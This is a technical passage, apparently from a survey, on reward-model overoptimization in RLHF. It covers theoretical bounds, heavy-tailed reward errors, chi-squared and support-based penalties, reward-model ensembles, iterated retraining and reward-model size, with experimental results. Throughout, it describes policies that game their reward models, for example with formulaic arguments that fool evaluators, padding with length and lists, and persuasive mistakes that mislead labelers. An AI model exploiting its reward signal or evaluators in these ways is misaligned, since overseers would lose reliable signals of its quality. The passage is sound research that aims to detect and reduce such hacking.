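In their mathematical model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (This σ is unrelated to the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model.) Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy chooses among suitable responses without any information about their rewards, so its average reward is μ. The optimized policy also has the results of M comparisons, and it can move at most K nats from the reference policy on average. Its expected gain in gold reward is then at most

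σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The proof has two halves, one for the KL budget and one for the data.

**The KL budget.** For any function f, the average of f under the optimized policy is at most the KL divergence plus the log of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Let f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the reference policy R is normal, so the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2). Dividing by t gives

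gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

**The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than Z, the gain from the best suitable response in the data, or zero if they are all below average. Since e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R−μ)) over these responses, its average is at most

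1 + 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).

The average of Z is at most the log of this bound divided by t, so

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and minimizing it gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also give a method that comes close to the upper bound. It picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which reveals their complete order. The policy then draws as many of the suitable ones as the KL budget allows and chooses the highest-ranked. For large budgets, the gain is about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Because log √M is half of log M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. The gain grows at the same rate when the labels are noisy.

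The researchers conclude that the KL budget K should be about log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is a stylized measure of how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. With 300,000 comparisons, the data term log(1 + 2pM) is 13.3 nats if p is 1 but only 6.4 nats if p is 0.001. Because p is stylized, the formula gives developers only a rough guide.

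The theorem also limits the gain without implying that gold reward will fall. In the proof that policies can approach the limit, the proxy reward for each response is its expected gold reward given the data. A policy's average proxy and gold rewards are then equal, so overoptimization can't occur at any K. Exceeding the budget is dangerous because real reward models differ from this ideal proxy.

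#### Testing the law with up to 300,000 comparisons

To test the dependence on M, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt. For each setting, the researchers compared ten proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the value of n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward.

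For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The peak clearly grows much more slowly than √M, but the fits for √(log M) and log M are too close to tell apart for this proxy. With the two larger proxies, √(log M) predicted the noise-free results significantly better.

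Reweighting the sampled responses to imitate ideal KL-penalized training gave similar results. The results also persisted when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preferences, although log M then fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

The benefit of more data therefore grows very slowly. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by another 1.02 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons in total. The fitted lines also include a constant, so the measured gain need not grow by exactly 40%. Even this slow growth may overstate the benefit of extra labels alone, because the researchers added comparisons by adding prompts. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts, so some of the improvement probably came from a greater variety of prompts.

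All of the responses came from the same 4-billion-parameter reference policy, so the experiment didn't test the effect of policy size. That policy was almost seven times as large as the smallest proxy, but nobody trained it against the proxies or replaced it with a stronger one. In the formula, a stronger policy could change the largest possible gain through σ, the spread in quality among its answers. Halving σ halves that maximum for the same K and M.

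### When reward errors have heavy tails

The KL half of the proof works because extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution. The same argument limits how much the proxy reward can rise, but only if the reward model rarely gives extreme scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the limit disappears when the scores have a heavy tail, meaning the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t.

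For an example of such a distribution, suppose the probability that the reference policy's answer scores above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. The average score is 1.5. The policy can raise its average by making a few extremely high-scoring answers more common:

| Scores made more common | Probability before | Probability after | Rise in average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
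| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

The proxy reward rises by the same amount in both cases, but the KL is about 500 times smaller in the second. If the scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, raising the average reward by 15 would take at least 150 nats. Going further into the tail reduces the KL toward zero, and the policy could raise its average reward by any amount this way. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", because nearly all the policy's answers are the same as before and their true quality hardly changes.

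The theorem requires a heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite average. Its conclusion that true quality doesn't improve also requires the true quality of the reference policy's answers to be light-tailed. These conditions guarantee that such policies exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow during training. Training also can't reinforce an extreme answer without first sampling it, and an answer with a probability of one in a billion is unlikely to turn up in an ordinary run.

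#### Light tails are not enough

If the reward model's error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then gradually weakening the KL penalty raises the true quality of the ideal policy without limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the average, and those errors have a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors. Selecting for higher scores can't raise average quality to more than one standard deviation above the mean, even though neither quality nor error has a heavy tail.

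Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this general kind explains the overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The features that produce the largest errors may also make answers worse.

#### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

The evidence so far suggests that KL penalties usually don't keep a strong policy from exploiting a weak reward model. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores for random text. Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify.

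Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for the token sequences that Starling scored highest. The best sequence they found was so improbable under the Llama model that using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. But they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

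Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. To study heavy tails, they created them artificially by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping the score's sign. They then trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters against this modified proxy, which had 0.5 billion. A stronger reward model with 1.7 billion parameters provided the gold reward.

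With a KL penalty and transformed scores, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Because the transformation doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, it didn't affect the reward model's accuracy on comparisons and wouldn't affect which answers best-of-n selects. A developer who checks only that accuracy wouldn't notice the difference.

The gold reward was much more stable when the penalty used Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalize large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. But the penalty coefficient was the same throughout, and Rényi divergence is always at least as large as KL for the orders tested, so some of the improvement may have come from a stronger penalty.

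Neither study measured how the tails change as the policy becomes more capable. The relevant tail is in the distribution of the reward model's scores for the reference policy's own answers, so a reward model that is safe with one reference policy could have a heavier tail with another.

### Chi-squared penalties

The second-order Rényi divergence is a function of the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = average over π's answers of [ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1 ].

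KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. If training makes an answer 1,000 times more likely, its log ratio is only 6.9. In the heavy-tail example, moving from scores above 1,000 to scores above 1,000,000 reduced the KL from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats. The same change would raise chi-squared from about 100,000 to 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would strongly discourage this kind of exploitation.

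Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved that chi-squared also gives a guarantee about true reward. They assume that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r on the reference policy's behavior. We can put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error, where the error has standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Training can raise the average error by at most √χ², and therefore

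true gain ≥ [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ] / r.

Suppose training raises the proxy reward by 2 standard deviations and χ² is 9. If the correlation r is 0.8, the true reward must have risen by at least (2 − 1.8)/0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations. If r is 0.6, the bound is −0.67, so the true reward may have fallen. The correlation has to hold for the policy the developer is about to train. If a reward model is less accurate on a stronger policy's answers, r is lower and that policy needs a stronger penalty, even with the same reward model.

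This suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the gold standard. They used five random seeds for each setting:

| Training | Median gold reward |
|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

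Both penalties prevented the collapse. The chi-squared penalty did slightly better, but its 0.13 advantage is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27). Its results also varied less between seeds (standard deviation 0.07), and it worked over a wider range of coefficients. The wider range may be more useful in practice than the small advantage, because the table reports each penalty at its best coefficient, and a developer without a gold reward wouldn't know which coefficient that was.

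*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tightened the guarantee by finding the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. In the example with r = 0.6, the paper's formula raises the bound from −0.67 to −0.59. Across five test environments, its methods achieved better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

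#### Common errors and long tasks

A chi-squared penalty helps most against errors that start out rare. If the share of overrated answers rises from 0.1% to 50%, √χ² is at least 15.8, but if it rises from 10% to 50%, √χ² can be as low as 1.3. The first minimum is about twelve times the second, compared with about five times for KL. Switching to chi-squared would therefore help much less with a strong policy whose ordinary answers already contain many convincing mistakes.

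The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of individual actions, so it can also fail when an agent takes many actions, because small changes in each one can add up to very different outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues studied this in the diabetes simulation, using a proxy that favored spending less on insulin and a true reward based on the patient's health. The reference policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands). Training with a KL penalty on individual actions gave a slightly worse −73.4, while a chi-squared penalty on how often the policy reached each combination of situation and action raised it to −47.6.

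For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. They can differ for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation, so results from single responses may make KL penalties look safer than they are for such agents.

### Staying near the reward model's training data

KL and chi-squared both measure distance from the reference policy, but a reward model is more likely to be accurate on responses like those in its own training data. That data may cover some responses far from the reference policy and miss some that are close to it.

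Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a reward model that scores responses and also predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in the responses it was trained on. They call a token unsupported if its predicted probability is zero, though in practice this requires a cutoff because a language model gives every token some probability. During reinforcement learning, their method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the value of supported ones unchanged.

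To check whether support predicts the proxy's accuracy, they compared responses from training with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the response from training contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1% when it contained an unsupported one. Unsupported tokens became much more common as ordinary training began to overoptimize.

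In the main experiments, the policy was Alpaca-7B and the proxy reward models had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, so the policy was 2.6 to 9 times as large as its reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. With all three proxies, the new method kept gold reward rising along with proxy reward and reached the highest gold reward of any method tested. Policies with KL penalties began to overoptimize closer to the reference policy, while the new method let the policy move further without a decline in gold reward.

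This is better evidence about a strong policy with a weak reward model than the chi-squared results, but it has the usual weakness of a synthetic gold standard. The method also can't correct errors within the supported region, where the proxy still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of comparisons. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may fail to learn the right preferences. If labelers consistently preferred a certain kind of misleading answer, that answer would fall within the supported region and the method wouldn't change its score.

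A persuasive false argument can also consist entirely of ordinary words in a plausible order, so checking support token by token may not detect it. If all the training responses came from a weaker model, the restriction could keep a strong policy from writing answers that the weaker model couldn't have written. Loosening the restriction would allow better answers, but the policy would also write more that the reward model can't judge reliably.

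## Do reward model ensembles and retraining close the gap?

A KL penalty leaves the reward model's errors in place and limits how far the policy can go to exploit them. Ensembles and retraining are meant to reduce the errors themselves. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Retraining updates the reward model during optimization so that it stays accurate on the answers the policy now writes. Both have raised gold reward in experiments where the policy was several times as large as its reward models, although in one study an ensemble left a policy worse than it was before training. Neither method can be relied on to correct mistakes that every reward model learned from the same labelers.

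### Three ways to combine reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores that several reward models give to the same answer:

- the mean of the scores
- the worst case, which is the lowest score
- the mean minus c times the variance of the scores, where c sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer

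Here is an invented example with three reward models and c = 0.5:

| Answer | True quality | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Fools one reward model | 0 | 4.0, 0.0, 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | −0.29 |
| Fools all three | 0 | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

The scores for the answer that fools one reward model have a variance of 3.39, so the variance penalty lowers its score from 1.4 to −0.29. The mean still ranks this answer above the honest one, while the worst case and the variance penalty rank it below. But all three methods give their highest score to the answer that fools every reward model, because there is no disagreement to penalize.

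Taking the lowest score in the ensemble also requires the reward models to score on a common scale. Otherwise, a model that scores every answer to a prompt lower than the others do would always supply the lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

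#### How much correlated reward models help

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much an ensemble gains from extra members. Suppose each of k reward models makes errors with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their mean score has variance

v = s² [ 1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k ],

which is the variance that k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent reward models would give. If ρ is 0.5, five reward models are worth 1.67 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

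The same variance limits how much best-of-n can overstate quality. If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log n) on average. With s = 1 and n = 16, this limit is 2.35 for one reward model and 1.05 for five with independent errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five reward models lower the limit only to 1.82, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 1.67.

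Afrin and Shihab also proved that we can't detect a shared error from the scores alone. We'd see the table's scores of 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8 if the answer's quality were 2 and the errors were small, but also if its quality were 0 and every reward model overrated it by about 2. Since the scores are the same in both cases, no method of combining them can distinguish the two.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as a mean ensemble of independently trained reward models grows, the ideal policy approaches the one that would result from optimizing the average score over all possible training runs. The remaining difference in gold reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of reward models. If that average score is biased, adding reward models only brings the policy closer to the biased result. The theorem's worst-case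 error grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, so under strong optimization its guarantee could require a very large ensemble.

### Early results with small reward models

Coste and colleagues used the synthetic design from Gao and colleagues' scaling laws, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and their reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, so the policy was about 1.1 to 200 times as large as the reward model. An ensemble usually contained five reward models trained on the same data, differing only in their final layer's starting weights and the order in which they saw the data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

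With best-of-n and the 44-million-parameter reward models, selecting by the ensemble's worst-case score or by its mean with a variance penalty led to no overoptimization. Selecting by the mean alone did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. However, the largest n was 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, so the search may have been too weak to find errors that the reward models shared.

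PPO moved the policy much further, and the worst-case and variance-penalty objectives reduced overoptimization under PPO without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to do the same, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. The conservative ensembles also helped with the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, which were almost as large as the policy.

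When PPO optimized the mean with noisy labels, the variance among the reward models' scores rose about 2.5-fold during training. With the variance penalty, it rose only about 20%. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving toward answers that some of the reward models overrated, which explains why penalizing disagreement helped.

However, these experiments did not test a systematic blind spot, and real labelers may consistently prefer the same kind of wrong answer. The researchers flipped labels at random, so about three quarters of the labels were still right for every kind of answer, and a reward model with enough data could learn the correct preference despite the noise.

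Storing and running five reward models also takes a lot of memory and compute. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, reduced both by giving one reward model three output layers and using the lowest of the three scores. With a policy and reward models of 1.3 billion parameters each, this method reached a similar gold reward to three separate reward models, and used less memory and training time. The three output layers share the rest of the network, so they probably share more errors than separate reward models do. The experiment may not have revealed these errors, because its 6.7-billion-parameter gold model came from the same model family.

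### Errors that survive in more diverse ensembles

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether more varied reward models share fewer errors. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each, mostly on human preferences. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage of training.

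Reward models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data but often gave their highest scores to different answers. For two reward models with different pretraining, the top-scoring answer out of 16 differed more than half the time. In best-of-n summarization with the largest reward models, an even larger T5 reward model was used to compare the selected summaries with the starting policy's. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining.

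In reinforcement learning, the gold reward fell most often with a single reward model and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. With these more diverse ensembles, it fell only when the reward models had 220 million parameters, less than a third the size of the summarization policy. This is consistent with weak reward models being harder to protect from overoptimization, but the study did not vary policy size. Evaluation with a separate judge that was not trained on the same preference data showed more reward hacking than evaluation with the T5 gold model, so the T5 results may be too optimistic.

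All five reward models rewarded some of the same faults, even though their pretraining differed. A policy trained to be helpful began to write about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained on general quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained on factual accuracy.

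The human labels showed no clear preference for the lists, so reward models can share errors that their labelers never made. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well on ambiguous answers like those in the training data, but underestimate it on unfamiliar ones. The policy can move to unfamiliar answers where all the reward models make the same error.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee enough variety to prevent overoptimization. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on grade-school mathematics. Four evaluators (the policy itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families) each estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed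 while the reward kept rising, as also happened when the policy was the only evaluator. The policy had found formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted.

Averaging log probabilities is already fairly conservative, because one confident rejection would have removed much of the reward. If three evaluators accept an answer with probability 0.95 and a fourth accepts it with probability 0.01, the log average corresponds to a probability of about 0.30, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary mean.

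### When an ensemble did worse than plain training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compares a penalized ensemble with a method that needs only one reward model. In the GRPO variant it uses, an answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of its group. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so an error that flips the sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

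Their method estimates how easily this sign could flip. The reward model's last layer multiplies a list of features h by a list of weights w to produce the score. If A is the answer's advantage and h̄ is the group's average features, the smallest change to w that flips the sign has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. With ε = 0.1, an answer with Δ = 0.5 keeps 80% of its advantage, while one with Δ = 0.05 has its advantage multiplied by −1. The researchers chose ε so that a fixed share of the answers in each batch, between 10% and 50%, had a Δ below ε.

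The results below are the percentages of comparisons that each policy won against reference answers after training:

| Task and policy | Before training | Plain training | Penalized ensemble | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
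| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than plain training in all four summary settings. In both instruction settings, plain training made the policy worse, while the ensemble left it about as good as before training. In the first row, the ensemble made the policy much worse. One summary by the ensemble-trained policy is mostly the word "help" repeated.

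The first row doesn't show that ensembles are generally harmful. The ensemble contained three reward models with 410 million parameters each, while plain training used a single model with 1 billion. The small size of the models probably isn't the main reason for the poor result, because an ensemble of three 1-billion-parameter models had a win rate of only 5.9% in a single run. The ensemble also penalized the standard deviation, whereas Coste and colleagues penalized the variance and usually used five members. They found three members noticeably worse than four.

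With plain training, the 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, so stopping at the peak would have recovered most of the new method's advantage. But a developer would need something like the gold judge to know when to stop. The researchers also used the gold judge to choose every method's settings, so a developer without one might not get results as good as those in the table.

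#### One run with a much larger policy

Ono and colleagues also trained a 6.9-billion-parameter policy with a reward model of about a billion parameters. The policy's win rate rose from 46.4% to 87.3% with plain training and to 89.0% with the new method. This is direct evidence that training a policy against a much smaller reward model does not always lead to ruinous exploitation.

Each of these results comes from a single random seed, so they can show that a good outcome is possible but not how often it happens. Across three seeds, the win rates of smaller policies after plain training had standard deviations of 5.4 and 6.5 points in the two Pythia settings. The 41-point gain is much larger than this variation, so the larger policy probably did improve by this judge's standard, but the 1.7-point difference between the two methods could easily be chance.

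The 87.3% also can't be compared with the 1-billion-parameter policy's 21.0%, because a different gold judge, GPT-4.1 Nano, evaluated the larger policy. With that judge, the smaller policy still scored only 28.6% under plain training. But the two reward models were also trained on labels from different labelers, so policy size isn't the only possible explanation for the difference. The experiment suggests that a policy with seven times as many parameters doesn't necessarily collapse, but it can't show that a larger policy is safer.

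### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

An ensemble of reward models trained on the starting policy's answers may become inaccurate as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization to this mismatch. Its method periodically retrains the reward model using importance weighting, which gives a training example more weight if the current policy is more likely than the starting policy to produce it. When Ono and colleagues added this method to plain training with the 1-billion-parameter policy, the final win rate rose from 21.0% to 57.6%, again in a single run. Adding it to their own method gave 62.3%.

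Reweighting can't provide information about answers that are missing from the data. A developer can instead collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model on them, and optimize the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process with a 410-million-parameter policy. Their reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, so the policy was about 6 or 2.6 times as large. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled 1,000 new comparisons in each round, and they ran most settings with eight random seeds.

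#### Which data to use

Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at these distances whether the reward model was trained on all the data, only the latest data, or a sample from every round.

The comparisons in the fourth round helped partly because they were more recent. A reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons withstood optimization much better than the first round's model, which had just as much data. Using all 4,000 helped further, perhaps simply because there was more data. Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so the first round's reward model was probably especially poor.

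#### Which reward model and starting policy to use

With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores of all the rounds' reward models was no better than using the latest one. Averaging their weights into a single model didn't help much either. With 160 million parameters, the mean and the worst case improved substantially and came close to the results of training on all the data. Combining reward models may therefore work better when each one is reasonably good.

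Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from weights between those at the beginning and end of the previous round worked better on average, but the most severely collapsed runs still did not recover.

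A likely reason is that the overoptimized policy had stopped producing varied answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that feedback can't easily correct accumulated errors once this happens. If every answer contains the same fault, comparing two of them won't train the reward model to penalize it.

Gains continued through all four rounds but became smaller after the third for most methods. A small amount of overoptimization remained in every setting. Wolf and colleagues did not vary policy size, so their results don't show whether a stronger policy would need more rounds.

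### Can either remedy correct the labelers' mistakes?

A reward model's error has two parts:

score − true quality = (score − labelers' judgment) + (labelers' judgment − true quality).

Ensembles reduce the part of the first difference that varies between reward models. Retraining on new comparisons reduces the first difference on the answers the policy currently writes. The second difference is the same for every reward model that learns from the same labelers, and collecting more of their labels doesn't reduce it. In the experiments by Coste et al. and Wolf et al., the gold model was also the labeler, so the second difference was zero except where Coste et al. flipped labels at random.

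Whether retraining helps therefore depends on how often labelers recognize the policy's mistakes. Suppose they compare correct answers with persuasive wrong ones and choose the wrong answer with probability p. A Bradley–Terry reward model that learns this preference from enough comparisons scores the wrong answers higher by log[p/(1 − p)]. If p is 0.25, this difference is −1.10, and ideal training with a KL penalty of strength 0.2 makes the wrong answers 243 times less common relative to the correct ones. If p is 0.6, the difference is +0.41, and the same training makes the wrong answers 7.6 times more common. More retraining rounds or reward models would only make the estimate of this preference more accurate.

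A stronger policy could make retraining less effective if it writes more persuasive mistakes. The new comparisons would then contain the answers that labelers judge least reliably. If p rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over several rounds, retraining would go from discouraging these mistakes to rewarding them. None of these experiments tested this, because their labelers did not become less reliable as the policy improved.

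Le and colleagues found that reward models sometimes outperform the labelers they learn from, so some reward models might detect a mistake that the labelers missed. Training each reward model on labels from people with different expertise could also make the models' blind spots less likely to coincide. But if all the reward models still agree on a wrong answer, the developer needs information from another source to discover the error.

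Rentschler and Roberts used the policy as its own evaluator and included the correct answer in some of the evaluator's prompts. When 10% of the prompts contained the answer, accuracy remained stable during long training. With only 1%, it fell slightly but did not collapse.

Logarithmic rewards may explain why such a small share was enough. Once the evaluator accepts nearly everything, it might give two answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, so their rewards differ by only 0.04. If the evaluator has the correct answer, it might give a right answer 0.99 and a wrong one 0.001, so their rewards differ by 6.9. The few prompts with known answers can therefore strongly influence training.

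Afrin and Shihab point out that a developer who uses a stronger judge as the outside source must also consider that judge's errors. Noise in its verdicts looks exactly like an error shared by all the reward models. Using two outside sources solves this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. That independence is more plausible for an answer-checking program and a held-out judge than for two related language models.

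Checking a few answers works best against exploits that appear on many prompts, such as the formulaic arguments in the mathematics experiment. A policy that misleads its labelers about only one medicine would keep its reward unless the checked questions covered that medicine.

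## Does a larger or stronger reward model close the gap?

A larger reward model usually delays exploitation but doesn't reliably prevent it. Developers can also make a reward model stronger by letting it reason before scoring or by training it on better labels. In the most detailed test of reasoning, policies still hacked judges that had learned to reason without examples from a stronger judge. Policies trained against judges that had imitated a much stronger judge's reasoning got high scores from the gold judge, but they had learned to fool that judge too.

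### More parameters

Gao and colleagues' results on size came from proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and similar evidence exists for larger models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* optimized policies against reward models trained on one half of its comparisons and checked them with reward models trained on the other half. Larger reward models were more robust. The scores from the two sets of reward models also diverged more as the reward rose, which suggests that policies can exploit a reward model more easily at high scores. The paper warns that reward models trained on the two halves might share faults, which this check would miss.

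In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on about 82,000 comparisons, then optimized the same 7-billion-parameter policy against each. They evaluated the resulting policies on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with a baseline's, and on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with exact answers.

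The policy trained with the smallest reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. Its Arena-Hard score dropped substantially under "style control", which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length was much more stable and the style-controlled score was the highest of the four. AIME accuracy, which doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, was also about 3% higher than with the smallest reward model. Scores on programming benchmarks differed by less than 1%.

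The smallest reward model in this experiment was as large as the policy, and the largest was about ten times as large. The results therefore show that making a reward model larger can help when it is already as large as its policy, but the experiment didn't include a policy larger than its reward model.

#### Stabilizing a small reward model

The NVIDIA team also tried to get better results from the 7-billion-parameter reward model by changing the training recipe. All three recipes below used the same weak KL penalty. The step listed for each recipe is that of its best checkpoint before training collapsed.

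| Recipe with the 7B reward model | Step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over all tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Loss averaged within each answer first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| The same, with bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

Averaging within each answer first keeps long answers from dominating an update. Bounding the rewards between −1 and 1 limits the influence of extreme scores. Together, these changes nearly tripled the number of stable steps. The last change raised the ordinary Arena-Hard score by about two points and two programming scores by less than one, but the style-controlled score and AIME accuracy fell slightly. The differences are small, but some of the additional training may have improved only style, since a run can exploit its reward model without collapsing.

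With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these measures, including the KL penalty, and the results were about as good or slightly better. This test used a different policy with 8 billion parameters, so the reward model's size may not be the only reason.

Despite its size, the reward model wasn't reliable on every subject. In early experiments, adding mathematics prompts to this stage of training lowered AIME accuracy by 2%, so the team removed them and later trained the policy on mathematics with an automatic checker.

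### Reasoning before scoring

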